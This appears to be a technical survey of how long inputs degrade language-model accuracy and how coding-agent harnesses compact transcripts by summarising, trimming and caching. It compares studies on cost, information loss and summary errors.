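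Du and colleagues padded MMLU problems to 30,000 tokens with Paul Graham's essays. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the evidence and question word for word in 970 of 1,000 problems, as well as it could without the filler, but its accuracy on the problems dropped by 24.2%. Blank spaces hurt accuracy less than the essays did, but 30,000 of them still cut it by 48% on an addition task. Even when the spaces came at the start and the evidence was right next to the question, accuracy fell by up to 20%.

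In the strictest version, the software hid the filler from attention but kept counting its positions. The model could attend only to the evidence and the question, as in a short input, but these were thousands of positions apart. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% on the addition task and from 62.8% to 41.7% on MMLU. Mistral-7B, the other open model, fell from 53.8% to 42.0% on MMLU.

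Two larger commercial models lost much less accuracy when Du and colleagues added spaces. GPT-4o still added the numbers perfectly at 30,000 spaces, and lost 7 points on maths and 1 on MMLU. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on maths. A Claude model's MMLU score dropped by 67.6 points, but its results on two other tasks are identical to the decimal at every length, which suggests a copying error in the table.

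Du and colleagues' case for length can be set out as follows:

1. Models can recite the evidence exactly from a long input, so they have found it.
2. They still solve fewer problems than they do with a short input.
3. The loss remains when the filler is blank or hidden, so distraction cannot explain all of it.
4. Length itself therefore lowers performance, even when the model has found everything it needs.

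They propose having the model copy out the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a new call that contains only the copy. With 26,250 tokens of essay filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% with no filler, so a small part of the gain comes from copying out the problem rather than from the shorter input.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for retrieval, the task of finding a stated fact. Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. The rest was neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), the same filler hidden from attention, or more statements about secret codes. With visible neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96 to 100% of the questions correctly at every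 length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With more secret-code statements instead, its accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21%.

Liu's case against length, and against the test with hidden text, runs like this:

1. If length caused the loss, visible neutral text would cause it too.
2. In retrieval, 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text cost Qwen2.5-1.5B almost nothing.
3. Hiding the same text cost it 46 points, so hidden text does harm that visible text does not.
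4. Hidden text leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which a model never meets in training, so the test with hidden text measures the effect of that gap as well as of length.
5. Rival statements at the same length cost most of the accuracy, so retrieval fails because of competition.

Liu also measured attention directly. In short inputs, the heads that attend most to the evidence gave it 51% to 77% of their attention, depending on the model. With rival statements, this fell to 17% to 31%. Across 126,473 trials, the evidence's share of attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while length explained 2% to 8%. Liu did not test whether changing the attention changes accuracy, so the link is a correlation.

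The rival statements in Liu's experiment are unusually strong. Some gave the river a second code, and nothing in the input indicated which code was right, so the fall to between 11% and 21% partly reflects a question that even a careful reader could not have answered. In 2,048-token inputs, a single contradictory code cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's probability for the intended answer to about a quarter, and six or more cut it to about a thirtieth. Statements about the codes of other things, which a reader could easily rule out, did little harm. Liu could make this comparison only in short inputs, because every input of 4,096 tokens or more with rival statements contained at least one contradiction. At 32,000 tokens, there were 50 on average.

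The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In Liu's experiment the model only has to repeat a number, while Du and colleagues have it solve problems. Liu repeated the hidden-text test on MMLU with two other models and found a similar loss of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. Liu also found that 4,096 tokens of visible spaces cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's MMLU accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same length of visible neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. Spaces are a poor stand-in for neutral text, which weakens Du and colleagues' argument, but the drop they cause also shows that some kinds of added text hurt reasoning even without competing information. Liu has no MMLU results for visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens.

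The objection to hidden text also does not apply to one of Du and colleagues' findings. Adding 7,500 tokens of Paul Graham's essays, which were visible and do not compete with a maths problem or a list of numbers, cut Llama's accuracy on the addition task by 59%. The models in that experiment had 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Liu's retrieval models had at most 3 billion. Larger models seem to cope better. In the Context Rot Evaluation, MiMo-v2-Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi k2.5 solved 96 to 100% of the maths problems in about 64,000 tokens of neutral prose. DeepSeek and Kimi solved at least as many as they did without filler, and MiMo was on average within 2 points of its score without filler.

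Length therefore seems to lower accuracy on reasoning tasks somewhat for small models and only slightly for strong ones, at least up to 64,000 tokens. Rivals lower accuracy for both. The results for strong models agree with Arjmandi's finding that cutting only irrelevant text barely changed their scores. The same experiment also tested removing the middle of the input regardless of content. When this reduced BABILong inputs to a quarter of their length, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 92% to 31%, because fewer than 1% of the inputs still had the facts intact. Shortening inputs this way therefore tests the effect of losing evidence rather than the effect of length.

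### Four versions of one function

Suppose a coding agent has written four versions of a function in one session, each after comments from the user, and all four are in the transcript. When the user asks for a better error message, the model has to start from the fourth version. As with the poems about the sea in MRCR, all four match the request about equally well, and only their order identifies the right one. This corresponds to the case in the invented example above where the evidence has three rivals with the same score, so the current version gets a share of 0.24. The same problem arises with four drafts of a chapter, where the rivals are much longer.

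When an input contains several versions of the same item, the latest one counts. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested this rule by giving models a mixed stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools", and asking for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell steadily each time the number of updates multiplied, even when the researchers held the input's length constant. Marking the older values as outdated helped only a little.

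Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models, asking for either the first or the latest value in a category. With three values per category, the models averaged 94% on both questions. With 300 values, they averaged 25% on the first and 3% on the latest. More than half of the wrong answers about the latest value were earlier values from the same category, and the models almost never made up a value. Models differed widely. With 300 values, OpenAI's o1 recalled the first perfectly but ranked 35th of the 39 on the latest, while Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well on both.

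Four versions are close to the easy end of this range, so a strong model will usually choose the fourth if the user asks for it outright. Editing that version is harder, because the model writes the function token by token and can slip back to an older version at any changed line. For illustration, if the chance of a slip were 1% per changed line, a function with 30 changed lines would contain at least one outdated line in 26% of attempts. A model that nearly always picks the right version can therefore still return a mixture. Mixed code may run without an error, and a mixed chapter might bring back a character the writer cut two drafts earlier.

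Telling a model which text takes priority can work when the texts have recognisable sources. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes projects whose instruction file asked for one way of printing messages while all the existing code used another. Agents usually followed the outdated file, even when they had noticed the conflict. Adding one sentence about which source takes priority led them to follow the code in nine out of ten choices, across 40 projects and two agents. The agents could tell an instruction file from a code file, but four versions of a function in one transcript have no such difference in source unless the harness labels them.

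The agent can also reread the current file before editing it, which puts a fresh copy at the end of the input. Repeating a maths problem there helped all nine models at 8,000 tokens. But in the worked example, the input would then hold two copies of the current version and three old versions, all with equal shares, and the two current copies would have a combined share of 0.38. Deleting the three old versions instead would bring the current version's share back to 0.84. Deleting old versions of a function is fairly safe if the project's version history keeps them. It is riskier with drafts of a chapter, because the writer may later ask for the opening of the second draft with the ending of the fourth.

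## How compaction works

Deleting three outdated versions of a function is a simple form of compaction because it is clear which version is current. For most of a long transcript, it is harder to tell what to keep, so harnesses usually have a model summarise the older part.

### One compaction from start to finish

Pi's *Compaction Reference* describes the procedure in detail. By default, Pi compacts when fewer than 16,384 tokens of the context window are free, which is at 183,616 tokens for a window of 200,000. In the earlier example, where every turn adds 6,000 tokens, the transcript passes that point after turn 31. Pi then takes these steps:

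1. It counts back from the newest message until it reaches about 20,000 tokens, here the last three or four turns, and keeps that part word for word. It never separates a tool result from the request that produced it.
2. It converts the older messages to plain text and labels each one with its source, so that the model doesn't try to continue the conversation. It leaves out the model's reasoning and cuts every tool result to 2,000 characters.
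3. It sends this text to a model and asks for a summary under six headings: goal, constraints and preferences, progress, key decisions, next steps, and critical context.
4. It adds lists of the files that the agent has read and changed, which it takes from the record of tool calls.
5. It saves the summary with the session and builds the next input from the system instructions, the tool definitions, the summary and the recent messages. The agent then carries on with the task.

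If the summary takes up 2,000 tokens, the history in the next input shrinks from 186,000 tokens to about 22,000, and the agent has room for 27 more turns before the next compaction.

Cutting each tool result to 2,000 characters makes the summary request much cheaper. A tool result of 2,000 tokens has roughly 8,000 characters, so the summarising model reads about 40,000 tokens of results instead of 160,000. It never reads the other three quarters of each result, so if a test log ends with the list of failed tests, that list is missing from the text the model summarises.

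At the second compaction, Pi gives the model the first summary, the few turns it kept word for word last time, and the messages since then. By turn 60, a decision from turn 5 exists in the window only as a summary of a summary, and any mistake in the first version can pass into the second. The file lists avoid this because Pi carries them forward in code, without a model rewriting them. Tirmazi and colleagues found that Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Goose and Cursor also build each new compaction on the previous one.

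### Selecting and summarising

Tirmazi and colleagues divide compaction methods into selecting methods, which keep some parts of the transcript unchanged and drop the rest, and generating methods, which write new text, such as a summary.

Dropping the oldest messages is the simplest kind of selection. Inspect's *Compaction*, the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, calls this trimming. By default, the software keeps 80% of the conversation along with the system instructions and the original input. Tool-output clearing deletes the results of old actions but keeps the record that the agent took them, so the model can still see that it opened a file and can open it again. By default, Inspect keeps the three most recent results and deletes the model's written reasoning from all but the latest turn.

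Clearing old tool results can remove a large part of a transcript because they take up most of it. The survey *Context Compression for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) cites a JetBrains study in which tool results made up about 84% of an average turn for one coding agent. On SWE-bench Verified, agents solved at least as many bugs with placeholders in place of old results as they did with summaries. The summaries also made runs 13 to 15% longer, apparently because they hid signs that the work was finished.

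Selection keeps the exact wording of the text it retains but omits everything else. In the example of the type error in a Python file, the harness has to compact just after the long test output arrives. If it drops the output, the agent may have no record of which tests failed, and if it drops the model's decision about the fix, the agent may have no record of having settled on one. A summary can include short versions of both the output and the decision.

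Tirmazi and colleagues proved that generating new text can need less space than selecting existing text. They treat compaction as a game in which the harness must produce a text of limited length before it knows the next question. An opponent then chooses the question, and the model must answer it from that text alone. Computer scientists have long studied the same situation as one-way communication, in which one person holds the data and sends a single message to another. The shortest compacted text that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that does so, so known limits on message length also apply to compaction.

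For some sets of questions, selecting needs more space than generating, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items. Suppose an agent has read 500 of a project's 1,000 files and must later say whether it has read a given one. Telling one file from 999 others takes at least ten bits, so a list of the 500 names takes at least 5,000 bits. A row of 1,000 yes-or-no marks, in the order of the project's file list, takes only 1,000. Real summaries are written in ordinary prose and are far less compact than this.

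### Compressing the model's internal cache

Some methods leave the text unchanged and shrink the stored computation that prompt caching reuses. This store is called the KV cache, after the keys and values it holds for each token. Attention uses a token's key to determine how much weight the token gets, and its value to supply the token's information. The survey describes methods that delete the entries of tokens that have received little attention, which reduces memory use by a factor of up to five. It also describes methods that store each number in two bits, which reduces memory use by a factor of about 2.6.

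Only someone who runs the model on their own machines can do this. A coding agent that calls a commercial model over the internet controls only the text it sends. Deleting entries also has the same weakness as selecting text, because tokens that look unimportant when the model first reads them can become essential for a later question.

### Five coding agents

Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Pi all use summaries, and most combine them with some selection. The table gives their default behaviour according to their documentation and to people who read their code in 2026.

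| Agent | Starts when | Stays word for word | Form of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The transcript nears the limit, at roughly 80% of a 200,000-token window | The project's main instruction file and up to five recently changed files, which it reloads from disk | Structured text |
| Codex | The transcript passes a token limit that depends on the model | The user's messages, or the items that OpenAI's server retains | An encrypted item for OpenAI models, a text in four parts for others |
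| Gemini CLI | The transcript fills about half the window | The latest 30% of the history | A structured "state snapshot" |
| OpenCode | The transcript exceeds the usable window | Recent messages | An ordinary message that it marks as a summary |
| Pi | Fewer than 16,384 tokens are free | About the last 20,000 tokens | Text under six headings, plus file lists |

Claude Code relies most on files on disk. According to Anthropic's documentation, it summarises the conversation, then rereads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently changed. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, it restores only the path. The model therefore sees the current code but depends on the summary for what it and the user said. Before summarising, Claude Code tries steps that take less computation, such as shortening large tool results. OpenCode also prunes old tool results, and users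 can turn this off separately, according to *How does context compaction work?*, a forum answer about its code.

Codex compacts a conversation in one of two ways, depending on the model. With models from other companies, it asks the model for a "handoff summary", which according to *Codex CLI Context Management Research* covers progress and decisions, constraints and preferences, remaining work, and critical data. Codex keeps this summary and the full text of all the user's messages, but not the original tool results. With OpenAI's own models, Codex sends the conversation to a special service that returns an encrypted item. Bolin writes that this item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation, which might suggest compressed internal data. But *Context Compaction Showdown* (2026) reports that Simon Zhou, who reverse-engineered the service, found instructions closely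 matching those that Codex gives other models for a written summary.

Users cannot read the encrypted item, so they cannot check what it leaves out. Pi saves its summaries as plain text, so users can inspect them and keep using them after switching to another company's model.

Gemini CLI's compression loses some details when the snapshot is much shorter than the history, although Google's *Gemini CLI core* describes it as "designed to be lossless in terms of the information conveyed". The process is more thorough than most because a second model call checks the snapshot against the history and adds what is missing. But both calls have to choose what to keep without knowing what the user will ask for next.

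### Why agents keep the summary

An agent could avoid summaries of summaries by rereading the full transcript from disk and writing a new summary before every call. In Tirmazi and colleagues' example of an 800,000-token history, reading the history with Claude Fable 5 costs $8. Writing a 100,000-token summary adds $5, at $50 per million output tokens, and takes around 26 minutes, at about 65 tokens per second. The user would pay $13 in total and wait through the writing before the model began to answer.

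Prompt caching could cut the $8 cost of reading the history to about 80 cents, but it wouldn't reduce the cost of writing the summary or the wait. Writing a new summary on each of 100 calls would cost $1,300 without caching and take 43 hours. If the agent instead writes the summary once and keeps it, it can add 700,000 tokens before the history is back at 800,000. At 6,000 tokens per turn, that is about 117 turns, so the $13 summary costs about 11 cents per turn.

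A 100,000-token summary is far longer than usual. Claude Fable 5 could write a 1,700-token summary in about 26 seconds for under 9 cents, but it would still have to read the whole history every time. The cost of reading keeps rising because the transcript on disk never gets shorter.

### Who decides when to compact

In most products, the harness decides when to compact by comparing a token count with a fixed threshold. The threshold must be below the size of the context window, because the summary request also has to fit. OpenAI's developer guide, *Compaction*, lists this as a condition of its compaction service. OpenAI also offers a version in which its server tracks the token count, compacts in the middle of a reply and then continues. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same with thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000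 tokens, so the exact threshold may matter little for scores.

Users can also start compaction themselves with a command in Claude Code and Pi, which accepts a note on what to focus on, such as a particular bug. This helps because the user often knows what the next task is, while an automatic summary has to cover whatever might come up. Claude Code users can also change the threshold for automatic compaction, or summarise only the part of the conversation before or after a chosen message.

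A newer approach lets the model decide when and what to compact. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, compared it with the usual method using NOOA, an open-source harness from their employer, NVIDIA. In the harness-driven version, NOOA summarised the history at 80% of the token budget and kept the initial instructions and the ten latest events. In the model-driven version, the model saw a gauge of how full its window was and could replace any stretch of the history with its own summary. NOOA archived the originals, which the model could retrieve by number. The model was instructed to consider compacting only from 85%, and a warning appeared near the limit.

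Devoto and colleagues tested four models on two sets of tasks. OfficeQA Pro v2 has 90 questions about US federal receipts and expenditures, which the agent answers by searching a large collection of documents. MLE-bench Lite has 22 machine-learning competitions. The token budgets ranged from 8,000 to 512,000, and the smaller ones simulated much longer tasks. If a request still exceeded the budget, NOOA dropped the oldest events and tried again. After three failures, the run counted as wrong.

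GPT-6.1 Sol gained the most from compacting its own context. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, it answered 56% of the OfficeQA questions correctly, compared with 21% when the harness compacted. Kimi K3's score barely changed at that budget, from 41% to 43%, but it read 36 million tokens in total instead of 62 million. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved less than GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worse at small budgets than it did with the harness. All the differences shrank as the budget grew. On MLE-bench Lite, whose tasks probably need far less context, they were small and appeared only at the smallest budgets.

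Given the same tools, GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro compacted in 42 to 53% of tasks, while Opus 5.5 did so in only 4%. The table shows how much a typical compaction shortened the input, how often each model later retrieved the archived originals, and what it tended to do after the first warning at a budget of 64,000 tokens.

| Model | Input shrank by a factor of | Originals called back | After the first warning |
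|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.7 | 19% | Usually read the tool's documentation, then compacted |
| Kimi K3 | 2.1 | 7% | Compacted at once in about half of cases |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.8 | 3% | Often looked through the history first |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.5 | 14% (few cases) | Mostly gave a final answer |

Opus 5.5's low scores at small budgets may therefore come from stopping early rather than from bad summaries.

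The timing also depended on the instructions. Without the line about waiting until 85%, Kimi K3 first compacted at a median of 29% of a 128,000-token budget instead of 84%. Opus 5.5 almost never compacted with the line, but did so at 16% without it. Devoto and colleagues call such early compaction "context anxiety". At budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower with early compaction than with the harness-driven version.

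Training is a likely reason for these differences. Kimi K3's developers penalised it during training for exceeding a token budget, which may have taught it to save tokens even when it has plenty. OpenAI has added an experimental mode to Codex in which the model can open a new context window and continue from notes and saved history. The mode is off by default, according to *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Devoto and colleagues suspect GPT-6.1 Sol had training of this kind, but they don't know how any of the four models was trained.

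The two versions also differed in more than who decided when to compact. The model-driven version could choose which events to summarise and could recover the originals, while the harness always kept the last ten events, however long they were. Ten long documents could nearly fill a 32,000-token budget. Some of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain may therefore come from recovering the originals or choosing the events, and a harness could offer both without letting the model decide when to compact.

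### When it is cheaper not to compact

Compaction can cost more than it saves, because a summary breaks the prompt cache for the recent messages that follow it. Suppose that, at Claude Fable 5's prices, the provider has cached 180,000 tokens of history, and the harness keeps the latest 20,000 and summarises the other 160,000 in a separate request. Reading those 160,000 tokens without the cache costs $1.60, writing a 2,000-token summary costs 10 cents, and storing the new history in the cache costs 28 cents, for a total of about $1.98. Each later call then reads 158,000 fewer cached tokens, which saves 16 cents, so the compaction breaks even on the thirteenth call. If the agent adds 6,000 tokens per turn, it has 27 turns until the next compaction, so it saves money overall.

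But DeepSeek V4 Flash charges 14 cents per million new tokens and 0.28 cents per million cached ones. Rereading old text is so cheap that the same compaction would take 58 calls to break even, even before counting the cost of writing the summary. The next compaction would come long before that.

Louis Bouchard (2026), in *Context Engineering in 2026*, reports measurements of this effect on a tutoring program that answers questions about programming courses. In the main test, a student first mentions a fact about themselves, such as a weak topic. Ten turns of real student questions follow, and then a question that depends on the fact. Using Gemini 3.5 Flash, Bouchard's team compared keeping the full history with the program's normal settings, which cleared old tool results and summarised the conversation once it passed 30,000 tokens.

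| | Full history | Clearing and summarising |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per turn | $0.11 | $0.24 |
| Wait for the first word | 17 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Questions about the early fact answered correctly | 92% | 38% |

The version with summaries sent about 41% fewer tokens than the version with the full history but cost twice as much, because 87% of the full history's input was billed at the cached price. Clearing tool results also raised the cost, because the agent fetched the same course material again. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, keeping the full history cost about a third as much as the normal settings. The model answered 95% of the questions about early facts with the full history, compared with 32% when it summarised first.

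These settings are a harsh test of compaction. A single call could add up to 100,000 tokens of course material, more than three times the threshold for compaction, so the program kept summarising its history. Claude Code and Pi would wait until 160,000 tokens or more before compacting. The program answered every question about the early fact in runs with up to three compactions, and one in three in runs with five or six. Bouchard acknowledges that the percentages come from only one or two trials per setting.

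Bouchard's team found one cheap way to shorten the history, which was to cap every tool result at a fixed length before it entered the transcript. In a separate comparison on DeepSeek, this cut the cost per turn by 38% with no loss of recall. Unlike clearing old results later, capping never changes text that the provider has already cached. The team also tried sending the summary request as an extra message at the end of the unchanged history, as Codex does, so that the model could read the history at the cached price. This made the summaries 87% cheaper, but the total cost was still 14% higher than with capped results and no summaries.

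Bouchard applied different prices to the same recorded runs and estimated that keeping the full history is cheaper than compacting it as long as cached input costs less than about 55 cents per million tokens. Near that price, the full history was cheaper over 22 turns but more expensive over 36. Cached input costs about a dollar per million tokens on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so compaction should save money in long sessions with those models. Bouchard's program now runs on DeepSeek V4 Flash and summarises only at 800,000 tokens, which its sessions have never reached.

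The effect on cost is smaller when compaction happens less often. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) compared 200 sessions with compaction to 200 without. Total token use was almost identical, at 108.7 million with compaction and 108.4 million without, and the summaries accounted for about 2% of the total. The share of the input that a cache could reuse fell only from 98% to 96%. But the model took longer with compaction, 84.2 hours instead of 73.8.

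Providers could also reduce the computation that compaction requires. Devoto and colleagues altered the software that runs the open model Qwen3.6-27B so that, after a summary, it reused the stored computation for unchanged text instead of processing that text again. This reduced the work of reading the input by 4 to 15% per request, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The method is approximate because the reused computation still reflects the old history that the summary replaced.

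## What summaries lose

When Pi compacts the transcript in the earlier example, it replaces about 166,000 tokens with a 2,000-token summary. Much of the deleted text, such as the output of tests that have since passed, is no longer useful. But the agent will need some of the rest, and the summary contains no sign of what is missing.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, argue that no method of summarising can guarantee to keep everything a later step needs. With its premises written out, the argument is:

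1. A summary has a maximum length, which is far shorter than the history.
2. There are therefore fewer possible summaries than possible histories, so some different histories must produce the same summary.
3. The model writes the summary before it knows what the agent will need next.
4. If a later question has different answers in two histories with the same summary, the model sees identical text in both cases and cannot reliably answer both correctly.

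A user might settle on seven retries for failed network requests in one session and five in another, while both summaries record only that the user chose a retry limit. A longer summary is more likely to include the number, but it takes up space that compaction was supposed to free, and its length is still limited.

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, put a lower limit on the errors. They measure information in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question:

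chance of error ≥ (bits the answer needs − bits in the summary − 1) / log₂(number of possible answers)

Suppose the user asks which of a project's 1,000 files the agent has read, and each file is equally likely to have been read or not. The full answer needs 1,000 bits. With a summary of 600 bits, the formula gives an error rate of at least 399/1,000, or about 40%. This is a weak lower bound, because the model would have to guess the other 400 bits correctly, so the true error rate would be close to 100%.

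Most of the difficulty comes from the third premise. Colaco and Lahjouji estimate that a model that doesn't know the question has to store only as many extra bits as it takes to name the question. That seems far too low for an agent. If a user will ask a yes-or-no question about one of 1,000 files, naming the file takes about ten bits. A model that knew which file it was could store just the one-bit answer, but a model that doesn't know has to store all 1,000 answers to be sure of having the right one.

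### Compaction as a message

Tirmazi and colleagues showed in August 2026 how long a summary has to be. Their theory uses the game described earlier, in which an opponent chooses the question after the harness has compacted the history. In the selection version, the harness can only keep existing items, such as file names, error messages and decisions. In the generation version, it can write any text that fits the budget. In both versions, the harness scores between 0 and 1 depending on how well the kept items or written text answer the question.

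Generation is equivalent to one-way communication. A strategy in the generation game consists of one function that turns the history into a text and another that turns the text and a question into an answer. In one-way communication, the sender computes the first function and the receiver computes the second. Every compaction method is therefore also a communication method with the same length and errors, and vice versa.

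The theory shows which questions require a summary to keep more information. Suppose an agent lists the outside packages a project uses, and after compaction the user asks whether any of them has a known security hole. The user's list of unsafe packages could name any package, so the summary has to identify the project's packages exactly. For *N* packages out of *U* in existence, that takes at least *N* × log₂(*U*/*N*) bits. For 500 packages out of three million, that is about 6,300 bits, or 800 bytes. The agent can't answer the question from a summary that describes the packages without naming them, even a much longer one.

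No model can do better than the lower limit, because it cannot extract information that the text does not contain. But the theory does not guarantee that a language model can write or read a text as short as the limit allows. The theory also covers only a single compaction, the most favourable case, because each further compaction starts with only what the previous one kept.

### A test with 15,000 web addresses

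Tirmazi and colleagues then compared a commercial service with the theoretical limit. They placed 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, in a conversation with Claude Opus 4.8 and had Anthropic's compaction service summarise it. They told the model that it would later be asked only whether given addresses were on the list, and that it could represent the list in any way. They asked 200 such questions, half of them about addresses on the list, each in a new request that contained only the summary and the question. They ran the test three times with different addresses.

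The model got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the questions wrong, about the same as guessing. With the full list in its context window, it got 2% wrong. The summaries were about 1,800 characters long. They described the kinds of addresses on the list, such as fake PayPal pages and sites about Montreal hockey, and contained a warning that many answers would be wrong. Copying out addresses would have helped little, since only about 30 fit in 1,800 characters.

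A Bloom filter can store such a list in much less space. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an address, a program applies several fixed formulas to it, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an address, the program looks at the same positions. If any bit is 0, the address is not on the list. If all are 1, the address is probably on the list, although other addresses may have set those bits. The space needed is:

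bits = 1.44 × number of items × log₂(1 / false-positive rate)

For 15,000 addresses and a false-positive rate of 1%, this gives 1.44 × 15,000 × 6.64, or about 143,500 bits, which is 18 kilobytes. The filter never misses an address on the list, so it would get about 0.5% of the test questions wrong, but it is ten times as long as the summaries. A filter as short as the summaries would get about a third of the questions wrong, which is still much better than guessing.

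The comparison concerns space, and it puts the model at a disadvantage. A language model cannot reliably compute several formulas for each of 15,000 addresses without running a program, and writing the 18 kilobytes as text would take about 24,000 characters. An agent that can run programs could save the list to a file and search it. Tirmazi and colleagues present the result as a snapshot of one service and one kind of question.

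### How predictable an agent's needs are

An agent's next step usually concerns the current bug, the file it has just edited or the latest message, and a competent summariser can guess that. The theory covers this case with a second version of the game, in which the questions follow a known pattern instead of being chosen by an opponent. Keeping the average error low in that version never requires a longer summary than keeping the worst-case error low, and often requires a much shorter one.

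*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* supports the objection. It tested five compaction methods with four leading models on three sets of long tasks, including PaperBench, in which agents reproduce published AI research. No method consistently beat a plain summary written by the agent's own model. One of the methods also saved the full earlier context to a file, which should have helped if the summaries had dropped much that the tasks required.

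*CompAct-Bench* (2026), by contrast, found a large drop in success after compaction. It used search, coding and office tasks that an agent solved reliably with its full history. Various models compacted that history to 10% of its length, and the agent continued from the compacted version. The agent succeeded in 46.0% to 68.5% of cases, depending on which model did the compacting, with an average of 56.7%. The choice of tasks exaggerates the loss a little, because compaction could only lower the score on tasks that the agent already solved. Even so, a drop this large means that the summaries often lacked something the agent needed.

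Both results make sense if most compactions do little harm and a few do a great deal. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found this pattern with GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. Most compactions only made the agent take extra steps, and a small number caused the severe damage. Compaction mostly made the agents less consistent from run to run, rather than making tasks impossible. As an illustration, if 2% of compactions did serious damage, about 18% of tasks with ten compactions would have at least one harmful compaction.

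Agents in AppWorld can also look up most lost information again, since the apps keep their data, but this doesn't help an agent that has no reason to suspect something is missing. According to *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), success declined as the space for the history shrank, and it declined more on longer tasks.

### Omissions and inventions

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents failed after compaction in two kinds of task: fixing bugs in SWE-bench Verified and answering hard web-search questions from BrowseComp. In about 90% of the failures, the summary left out something the agent needed. In the rest, the summary included something the history did not support, and sometimes also left something out. The table shows three of the paper's cases.

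| Task | In the history | In the summary | What the agent did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a first name that two people share and whose mothers also share a first name | Tom partly checked, Declan and Brian not yet checked | Only Declan and Brian still to check | Investigated Declan and never returned to Tom, the right answer |
| Remove calls to a function from one file but keep them in another | First file finished, second file to stay as it is | Remove the function everywhere | Removed it from both files and broke the code |
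| Find a publication about sideshow performers, one of them 18 inches tall | The performer is Tom Thumb | The performer is Jeffrey Hudson | Searched for the wrong man and never recovered the trail |

Errors like these go unnoticed when they happen. In the first case, comparing the summary with the history would reveal no false statement, because Declan and Brian were waiting for checks. Once the summary has replaced the history, every later step is consistent with the summary, so investigating Declan looks sensible. The broken code did fail tests, but a failing test draws attention to the code rather than the summary.

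A decision is especially easy to lose before the agent has acted on it, because it exists only in the transcript. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a coding agent whose first compaction came before it had built anything. The summary lost one of the agent's decisions, and the agent's behaviour changed as a result.

Summaries can also keep a statement but lose how certain it was. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents this in Claude Code, whose summaries recorded partial output from commands that timed out as confirmed results. Later sessions accepted those results without checking them. For example, a transcript might include a program's message that it has processed 4,000 records, even though the program timed out before saving any.

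Some of the invented content comes from the instructions for writing summaries. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agents, and 21 of them included instructions to state decisions or next steps. A model that follows such a prompt has to work out what should happen next as well as report what has happened. Min and Chen examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote on AppWorld with the prompt from the open-source agent OpenClaw. Another model judged whether the apps' output or the previous summary supported each entry.

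| Section of the summary | Entries | Share without support |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Things still to do | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending requests from the user | 1,384 | 86.1% |

These shares are upper limits, because the judge sometimes rejects entries that do have support. Unsupported entries were also correct almost as often as supported ones (90.6% versus 92.2%). But wrong entries can cause failures, because the agent acts on them. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure followed a particular summary entry. In 15 of these, the entry restated the task with a different meaning. For example, a user asked the agent to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into sending the whole list, and the agent sent titles that the friend had not asked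 for.

Chen and colleagues found mostly omissions, whereas Min and Chen found mostly misleading entries. The difference probably comes from the tasks. AppWorld agents can fetch lost data again and always see the original instruction, so omissions do less damage and inventions cause a larger share of the remaining failures. The two papers also counted differently, and Min and Chen used language models to label 35 runs from only ten scenarios.

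### Different summaries of the same history

A model can drop different facts each time it summarises the same history. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the same text and instructions ten times. For inputs of about 4,000 and 96,000 tokens, the table shows how much the summaries varied in length (standard deviation divided by the mean) and how similar they were in meaning on average (1 means identical).

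| Model | Spread, 4,000 | Spread, 96,000 | Similarity, 4,000 | Similarity, 96,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 24.5% | 42.9% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.8% | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.1% | 84.5% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
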